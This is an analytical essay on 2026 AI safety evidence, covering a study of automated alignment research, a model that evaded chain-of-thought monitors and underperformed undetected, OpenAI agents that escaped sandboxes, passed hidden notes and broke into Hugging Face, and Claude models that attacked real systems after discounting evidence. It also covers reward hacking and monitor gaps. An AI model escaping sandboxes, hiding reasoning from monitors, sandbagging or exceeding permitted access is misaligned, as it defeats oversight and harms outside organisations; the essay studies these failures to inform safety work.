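Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. When Anthropic re-created one of its 2026 incidents in a simulation, its newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had said the environment was fake. A model may behave unusually well if it thinks examiners are judging its conduct, but recklessly if it thinks nothing around it is real. Testers therefore need to know whether a model suspects a test and, if so, what kind of test it thinks it is in.

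### Fixes that still worked on larger models

The best recent evidence for transfer comes from an August 2026 study carried out in an Anthropic fellowship programme. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to look for training methods that would reduce ten common failures in small models. The failures included deception, flattery, cheating on tasks and revealing private information. For each failure, the study worked roughly as follows:

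1. Five agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research and proposed methods. Each method had about 30 minutes to train a small model.
2. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests of the failure. It rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability.
3. The agents saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.
4. The researchers checked the leading methods on a test the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations and on a larger model.

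The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that achieved 80% on two tests and 0% on a third would score zero, compared with an ordinary average of 53%. This prevented agents from scoring well by concentrating on the easiest test.

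Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for all ten failures, the top method improved the small model's score on the unseen test. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In the simulated conversations, the methods helped in almost every case. The agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers, though the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

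The study also suggests that transfer depends on the tests agents work towards, because their methods did not generalise when they had only one public test as a target. Developers who fix a fault by repeating the test that exposed it may therefore learn mainly how to pass that test.

These results are encouraging but cover a small part of the problem. The methods reduced the failures without eliminating them. The researchers also had to train each larger model afresh, so only the method transferred, not the small model's good behaviour. They chose failures that public tests can already measure, but nobody has a comparable test of whether a superintelligence would keep to its developer's aims once it could safely abandon them.

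The increase in size was also modest. A model's size is often measured by its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Going from two billion parameters to about a trillion would take four increases of 4.7 times each. If a method had a 90% chance of still working after each increase, independently of the others, it would have about a 66% chance of working after all four. Developers could test it again after each increase, but only until a failed test became too dangerous. The number of parameters is also only a rough guide to what a model can do.

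In this study, a strong AI system improved much weaker ones. With superintelligence, people and weaker systems would have to supervise something more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is about this harder problem, which researchers call scalable oversight.

### Better behaviour or fewer detections

It can be difficult to tell whether a stronger model has improved, as with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

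But Astra is also harder to monitor. Developers often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while it works. Astra controls this text better than Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Astra was also more likely than earlier models to change how it took notes when it knew someone was grading it.

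Fewer flags could therefore mean that a model misbehaved less or that monitors caught less of its misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and monitors flagged 90 of those cases. If they flagged Astra 45 times and still caught 90% of cases, Astra would have misbehaved 50 times. If they caught only 45%, it would have misbehaved 100 times, as often as Sol.

OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and points out that Astra evaded monitors mostly when testers told it to. These are good reasons not to assume that Astra conceals misbehaviour in normal use. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on LessWrong, still doubts that all of the apparent improvement in the model's behaviour is good news. More evidence from monitored reasoning can't settle this, because people dispute whether that evidence is reliable. OpenAI itself concludes that researchers need other ways to check a model's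 alignment.

### The OpenAI incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes two months of earlier warnings.

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left notes for one another in a shared internal service, and some reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance |
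| 27 June | Activity from a cybersecurity test set off a network alarm | Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 4–6 July | Heavy activity by agents made the service unavailable | Staff took it offline, withdrew the agents' access and blocked the known weaknesses. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents found a new way to exchange notes and another route to the internet | OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July |
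| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July |

The fault returned within days of a repair. OpenAI had closed the routes the agents used but had not changed their tendency to look for such routes. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

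OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for tampering with the systems around them. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

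OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* claims, based on later tests, that the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the original test was more dangerous than ordinary use. The later tests don't show that the same safeguards would stop a more capable system, and companies will still need to find out what their models can do without them.

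After the incident, OpenAI tightened its isolation and monitoring of agents and put more effort into alignment training. In August, it said that many training runs and tests involving Astra remained paused until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI also now requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use models of this kind internally.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published their own analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, which matter most for judging whether the company learns from small failures.

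### The Anthropic incidents

Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful code to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

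Anthropic initially reported that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. After further study, it concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased: the model dismissed strong evidence that the internet was real because accepting it would have interfered with its task. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer evidence, the model still continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

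Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, did similar damage for a different reason. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. The researchers replayed parts of this incident too.

| What researchers added to the replay | How often Opus 4.7 continued to act against the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
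| A more forceful instruction not to access the system | 0% |

A company that studied only the Mythos 5 incident might have trained its models to recognise real systems better. That would have helped little with Opus 4.7, which had already identified its target as real. Engineers can draw the wrong lesson even between two models from the same developer if they study what happened but not why.

Anthropic's tests before release had not shown how severe the problem was. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task had a legitimate obstacle. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable, and it now considers the choice a mistake.

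Anthropic has since added monitors that stop a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also expanded its alignment training and set stricter requirements for outside partners. To see whether newer models were safer, it built two simulations. One recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident and used an automated examiner to provoke bad behaviour. The other gave models ordinary technical tasks that they could complete only by probing or escaping a sandbox.

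| Model | Runs with severely harmful actions | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 in both simulations. But they did somewhat worse in the first than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the table doesn't show steady progress. Good behaviour in one simulation also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it took severely harmful actions in a third of its runs of the other simulation. Anthropic warns against reading much into small differences, because the results depend on how the automated examiner works.

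### Learning from the incidents or patching them

An optimist can reasonably say that these incidents have taught the field something. People survived them, investigated them and published much of what they found. Both companies identified reward hacking as a likely cause, and Anthropic tested the idea by training a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat for rewards and then giving it a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. That version attacked in 38% of runs, while the company's ordinary models never did.

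Anthropic also tested a remedy by continuing the training of a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more alignment exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. This is better evidence than an improvement from one model to the next, because the two versions shared the same starting point.

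A pessimist can reply that the companies are fixing individual faults while the underlying cause remains. OpenAI's researchers described reward hacking about a decade ago. Anthropic had seen milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, and it still hasn't found a single cause for the bias in Mythos 5. Its tests now cover the situations that led to the incidents, but it expects that other gaps remain.

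The pessimist can also point out that bad habits carried over from training to a test, where agents that had learned to cheat did something far more serious. This supports the view that we can learn about larger failures from small ones, but it also means that a minor fault in training can become dangerous in a more capable system.

Both readings fit the evidence so far. OpenAI's repair on 5 July was clearly a patch, while Anthropic's alignment training looks more like a general remedy. Anthropic thinks current methods can probably correct the particular failures it found, but it considers aligning extremely powerful models an unsolved problem. The optimistic reading would gain support if researchers correctly predicted how well a remedy works on stronger models, especially in situations that nobody designed with past incidents in mind.

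### Two proposed remedies

Kokotajlo's two remedies are realistic tests and safeguards that keep a failure recoverable. The tests would make the decisive attempt less of a first try, and the safeguards would make it less critical. Each remedy depends on assumptions that may not hold.

To test a system realistically, developers must know which features of the decisive situation matter and be able to reproduce them safely. The system would have to believe that it had a real opportunity to seize power when it did not. A commenter who asked Kokotajlo which techniques he had in mind had not seen any that worked very well on current models. Anthropic also expects that models' actions may eventually become too sophisticated to simulate realistically. Directly reducing a model's evaluation awareness, as in the experiments Hobbhahn described, might make it less likely to recognize a test, but wouldn't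 show testers which important conditions they had left out.

Safeguards keep failure recoverable only if at least one works when the others fail. Anthropic checked whether two of its existing monitors would have caught three of its incidents. One monitor blocks dangerous actions before they happen, and the other reviews a model's work afterwards.

| Incident | Blocking monitor | Later review |
|---|---|---|
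| Mythos 5 | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would probably have missed it |
| Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked 55% of actions | Would have caught it |
| Internal research model | Would have blocked only 7% of actions | Would have caught it |

Each monitor had a serious weakness, but together they covered all three incidents, which is the main argument for using several layers. The later review missed Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the share of actions the review flagged rose from about 1% to 50%. A model that can mislead one monitor this way might mislead others that read the same text, so developers can't assume that their safeguards will fail independently.

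Kokotajlo would also compensate AI systems for cooperating. This assumes that a system wants something its developers can provide, trusts them to provide it, and does not expect to gain more by taking control.

People also have to notice a failure while they can still stop it. In the forum discussion, one participant argues that an attempt isn't yet critical if people can abort it. Another agrees, but points out that a failure could happen too suddenly and quietly for anyone to intervene. OpenAI took about a week to detect that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That was soon enough to recover, but a week might be too long with a more capable system.

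Finally, someone has to be willing to stop when problems appear. One participant hopes that better tools for understanding the inside of AI models will expose problems early enough to turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. Another replies that the company would continue anyway for fear that a competitor would catch up. OpenAI's staff faced a much easier version of this decision on 27 June. They knew that agents were misusing an internal service, and they advised that the test could continue.
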